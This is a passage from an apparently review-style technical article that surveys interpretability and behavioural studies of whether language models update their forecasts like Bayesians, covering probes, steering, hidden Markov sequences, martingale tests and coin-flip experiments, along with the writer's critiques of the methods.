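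Levinson took the 50 tokens whose log probabilities varied most and compared the two kinds of prediction for each, separately for points near the corners and points in the interior. Five candidates passed on at least one of the two sets of points. None of the three control groups of randomly chosen features passed on either.

| Group | Features | Tokens the mixture predicted better, near corners | Tokens the mixture predicted better, interior |
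|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| Best control | 17 | 22% | 0% |

Three controls are too few for this contrast to mean much. If candidates and controls were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates about 29 percent of the time. The test also favors the mixture over any single feature, because three weights that sum to one contain two independent numbers, and the fit can use every feature in the group to compute them. Two unrelated features might together beat either one alone without forming a mixture. A comparison with the best pair of features would be fairer.

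Levinson also steered the model by adding a vector pointing toward one corner, then had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The best candidate, 768_596, scored 0.419, and the best control scored 0.358. Most other candidates scored no higher than the controls, so steering adds little evidence.

The corners of group 768_596 seem to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. This group is the only candidate that both passed the prediction test and had a steering score, which Levinson considers the strongest evidence of function in the study. But a single feature accounts for at least 97 percent of the group's activity at each corner, as one would expect from tiling. The mixture also lost its advantage in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most. Group 512_181 has the better predictive record, but the meaning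 of its corners was too unclear for a steering test. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and notes that confirming them would require text with reliably labeled hidden states.

### Inferring a distribution from a list of numbers

When a prompt contains synthetic data, the correct forecast is only partly known, because the experimenter knows how the data were generated but not what prior the model acquired from its training text. Forecasts that differ from a textbook posterior may therefore reflect a different prior rather than a faulty update.

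In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so one can compare its next-token probabilities directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities matched the true distribution well.

As the mean changed from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. Changing the standard deviation produced another curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99 percent in the last. However, a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means farther along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

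Sarfati and colleagues describe these activations as posteriors over the mean and standard deviation, but the experiment can't distinguish a posterior from a point estimate. After 100 numbers, the posterior over the mean has a standard deviation of about 10. Including this uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the correct forecast from 100 to 100.5, a difference too small to detect.

A sudden change of source gives better evidence about how the model updates. When the source's mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's forecast quickly centered on the new mean but became too wide, and it took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A Bayesian who assumed a fixed source would still put the mean at about 392 after 300 new numbers. The model's forecasts were therefore more like those of a Bayesian who thinks the source may change and is briefly unsure whether it has.

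Sarfati and colleagues then steered the last layer's activations from a mean of 300 toward 500. The usual linear method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the forecast to 500 but made it much too wide. Moving the activations along the curve kept the width close to 100.

The belief itself doesn't require a curved path, because the log probabilities of normal distributions of equal width are linear in the mean, apart from a constant that the softmax removes. Averaging the log probabilities for 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly the normal distribution centered on 500, with the same width. The distortion must come from how this model produces its forecasts, perhaps from its final normalization or from inaccurate probabilities far from the mean. As with the Mess3 network, edits this late test only how the model turns its final activations into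 a forecast.

### The rule behind forecasts on hidden Markov sequences

Dai and colleagues also tested 12 pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The prompt contained only the symbols, so a model had to learn the process while tracking its hidden state. As the sequences grew to 4,096 symbols, the forecasts generally approached those of a Bayesian predictor given the true transition and emission probabilities. The sequences were random and newly generated, so the models could not have memorized them.

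The researchers compared these forecasts with those of several known algorithms. An n-gram predictor uses only the last few symbols, with weights fitted to the sequence so far. Its linear version adds a separate contribution from each symbol, and its nonlinear version has a weight for every combination of those symbols. A spectral predictor estimates update matrices from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples, then uses them to update a belief-like vector step by step. None of these matched the models on every process and at every length.

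Dai and colleagues fitted ridge probes to the leading principal components of Qwen-3-1.7B's activations. This avoids the low-variance directions that made the least-squares probe's results misleading on Mess3. On a process with three hidden states, the probe recovered a noisy version of the fractal of beliefs.

They then copied information from one sequence's activations into another's and checked whether the most likely next symbol changed as predicted. One process changed state slowly and had noisy symbols, so an ideal predictor had to combine evidence over many steps. In the first three layers, a probe could read the belief, but replacing even the whole activation vector at the current position did not change the prediction as expected. In later layers, replacing the vector did, and so did the smallest edit that changed the probe's reading.

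In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe read the belief accurately, but replacing the whole vector with one from another sequence failed. In the last layer, this replacement gives the model's own forecast for the other sequence, so the failure implies that OLMo-2-1B forecast poorly even though it had the information it needed.

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use something like an n-gram predictor rather than optimal step-by-step inference. Editing the n-gram quantity changed Qwen's forecasts more than editing the spectral quantity did. But this comparison is uneven. The n-gram quantity is a set of scores for the next symbol, so editing it specifies the forecast directly and should change the forecast more easily than editing the spectral quantity, which is a hidden state that still has to be turned into a forecast.

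The forecasts are better evidence for the n-gram account. On the slow process, the model's forecasts matched the linear n-gram predictor's after 64 symbols, while the spectral predictor still lagged behind after 4,096. A short window discards useful evidence on that process, because information about the hidden state loses only about a tenth of its strength per step, leaving about two-thirds after four steps. A linear n-gram predictor would still count as explicit updating, since it learns its weights from the prompt by a general rule, but it would not maintain the full belief.

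### An axis for uncertainty

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked in pretrained models for the geometry that related work on Bayesian wind tunnels had found in small transformers, especially a direction that tracks the entropy of the forecast. They examined the last attention layer's value vectors. In three models, the absolute correlation between position along the vectors' main direction of variation and the forecast's entropy was 0.32 to 0.59 on mixed prompts. On mathematics prompts, it fell to 0.14 and 0.16 in two of the models.

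The researchers wrote prompts with a known posterior, each containing up to eight labeled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. They treated each label as noisy evidence about how often words are positive. In four of five models, the main direction correlated with the calculated entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the correlation was 0.03. The models' own entropies differed from the calculated entropy by 0.23 to 0.59 bits on average, compared with 0.003 bits for the small transformer on bijections.

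In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among the words in a prompt, and the correlation largely disappeared. They interpret this as the loss of usable evidence, but their formula for the reference posterior depends only on the number of positive and negative labels, so shuffling should leave the posterior unchanged. The models may have been responding to whether the labels suited the words, which the formula ignores.

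Agarwal and colleagues also removed the entropy direction from five layers of Pythia-410M. The direction's correlation with the model's entropy dropped from 0.27 to 0.07, but accuracy relative to the reference posterior changed by less than 1 percent. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it. A direction with a correlation of only 0.27 was unlikely to account for the whole computation, so the experiment does not rule out that the model represents its uncertainty elsewhere.

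### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect steering to Bayes' rule more directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They also added a steering vector for the persona, with strength m. If examples provide evidence and steering changes the prior, the two effects should add up in the log odds for the persona:

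$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

N is the number of examples and b is the log odds before any examples or steering. The evidence term resembles the one Wurgaft and colleagues used for training, with examples in place of training steps. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples, because the square root of 16 is 4, which offsets b. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number needed to four, so a small change in steering strength can cause a large change in behavior.

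The researchers fitted the four constants separately for each persona and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98 on average, so within a moderate range of strengths, the two effects add up almost as they do in the formula.

This supports a Bayesian description of the behavior but is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Adding a constant to the log odds has the same effect whether it is called a new prior or more evidence. A Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would gain the same amount of evidence from each, so α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues add the exponent because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from further examples. They also note that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, and that steering usually works in only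 one or a few layers.

### The martingale property

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, present the best-known evidence against the Bayesian account. They tested a property that Bayesian forecasts must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Given what the forecaster has seen, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

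$$P(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_{1:n})=P(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_{1:n}).$$

This is the martingale property. When a forecaster samples data from its own predictions, its forecast stays the same on average, because imagined data contain no new information. For the coin with a uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads after two heads is 3/4. It rises to 4/5 if the next toss is a head and falls to 3/5 if it is a tail. The average is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4.

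Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. They gave the models 50 coin tosses and let them generate more, one at a time. When the models generated 25 tosses, most passed the test, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. When they generated 100, failures were more common. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and disease. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

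The longer runs are hard to interpret because small errors accumulate when a model reads its own output. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each toss, it has a 22 percent chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63 percent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues note this problem and keep most of their runs short for that reason. Accumulated error less easily explains the failures in short runs on the normal distribution.

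The test also assumes that order does not matter. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would fail it, because their forecast for a distant toss would move back toward the prior. Llama-3.2's response to the switch from 300 to 700 suggests that language models' forecasts allow for such changes. Falck and colleagues therefore showed that the models they tested did not behave like Bayesians who assume a fixed coin, but the models could still be Bayesian in another way. Those models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, date from 2023 or earlier.

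### Later tests with coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared the predictions of newer open models with those of a Bayesian observer after each toss of a coin. All the models initially favored heads. Those without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example tosses worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, although those of Llama-3.1-8B did not match the coin's bias even after 100.

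The researchers then changed the probability of heads from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through 100 tosses. Ordinary Bayesian counting adapted too slowly to describe the models' forecasts. A version that shrinks both counts by a factor g before adding each toss fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. After a head, the update is

$$h'=gh+1,\qquad t'=gt,$$

and the forecast for heads is h/(h+t). If both counts start at 1 and g is 0.9, the forecast is 0.585 after HHT and 0.631 after THH, where ordinary counting gives 0.6 for both. Gupta and colleagues attribute most departures from the correct posterior to the models' priors and not to their updates. But the discount is itself a change to the update, and it makes recent tosses count for more. It would be reasonable for a coin that may change, but not for one known to be fixed.

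Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the martingale test, and a model that used exactly this rule would pass it. If the current forecast is p and the counts add up to S, the expected forecast after the next toss is (gpS + p)/(gS + 1), which equals p. So forecasts can have the martingale property and still depend on the order of the tosses. Another of Falck and colleagues' tests could detect the discount. It measures how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks as tosses accumulate, and discounting would slow this. In their experiments, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

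*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin tosses, one per turn of a conversation, and asked each time for a prediction of the next toss. The smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones frequently moved too far toward 0 or 1. A biased prior can't easily explain the overshooting. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, even a prior worth ten extra heads would raise the forecast only to about 0.77. One possible cause is that a model asked to predict a toss may favor the more likely side instead of reporting its probability.

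Samanta and colleagues also asked the models to infer from a series of movie ratings which of four types a user belonged to, then to predict the user's rating of another movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve to match. Telling a model to assume the type it had inferred sometimes improved its predictions, so at least some of the error arose after the inference, when the model used its belief to predict the rating.
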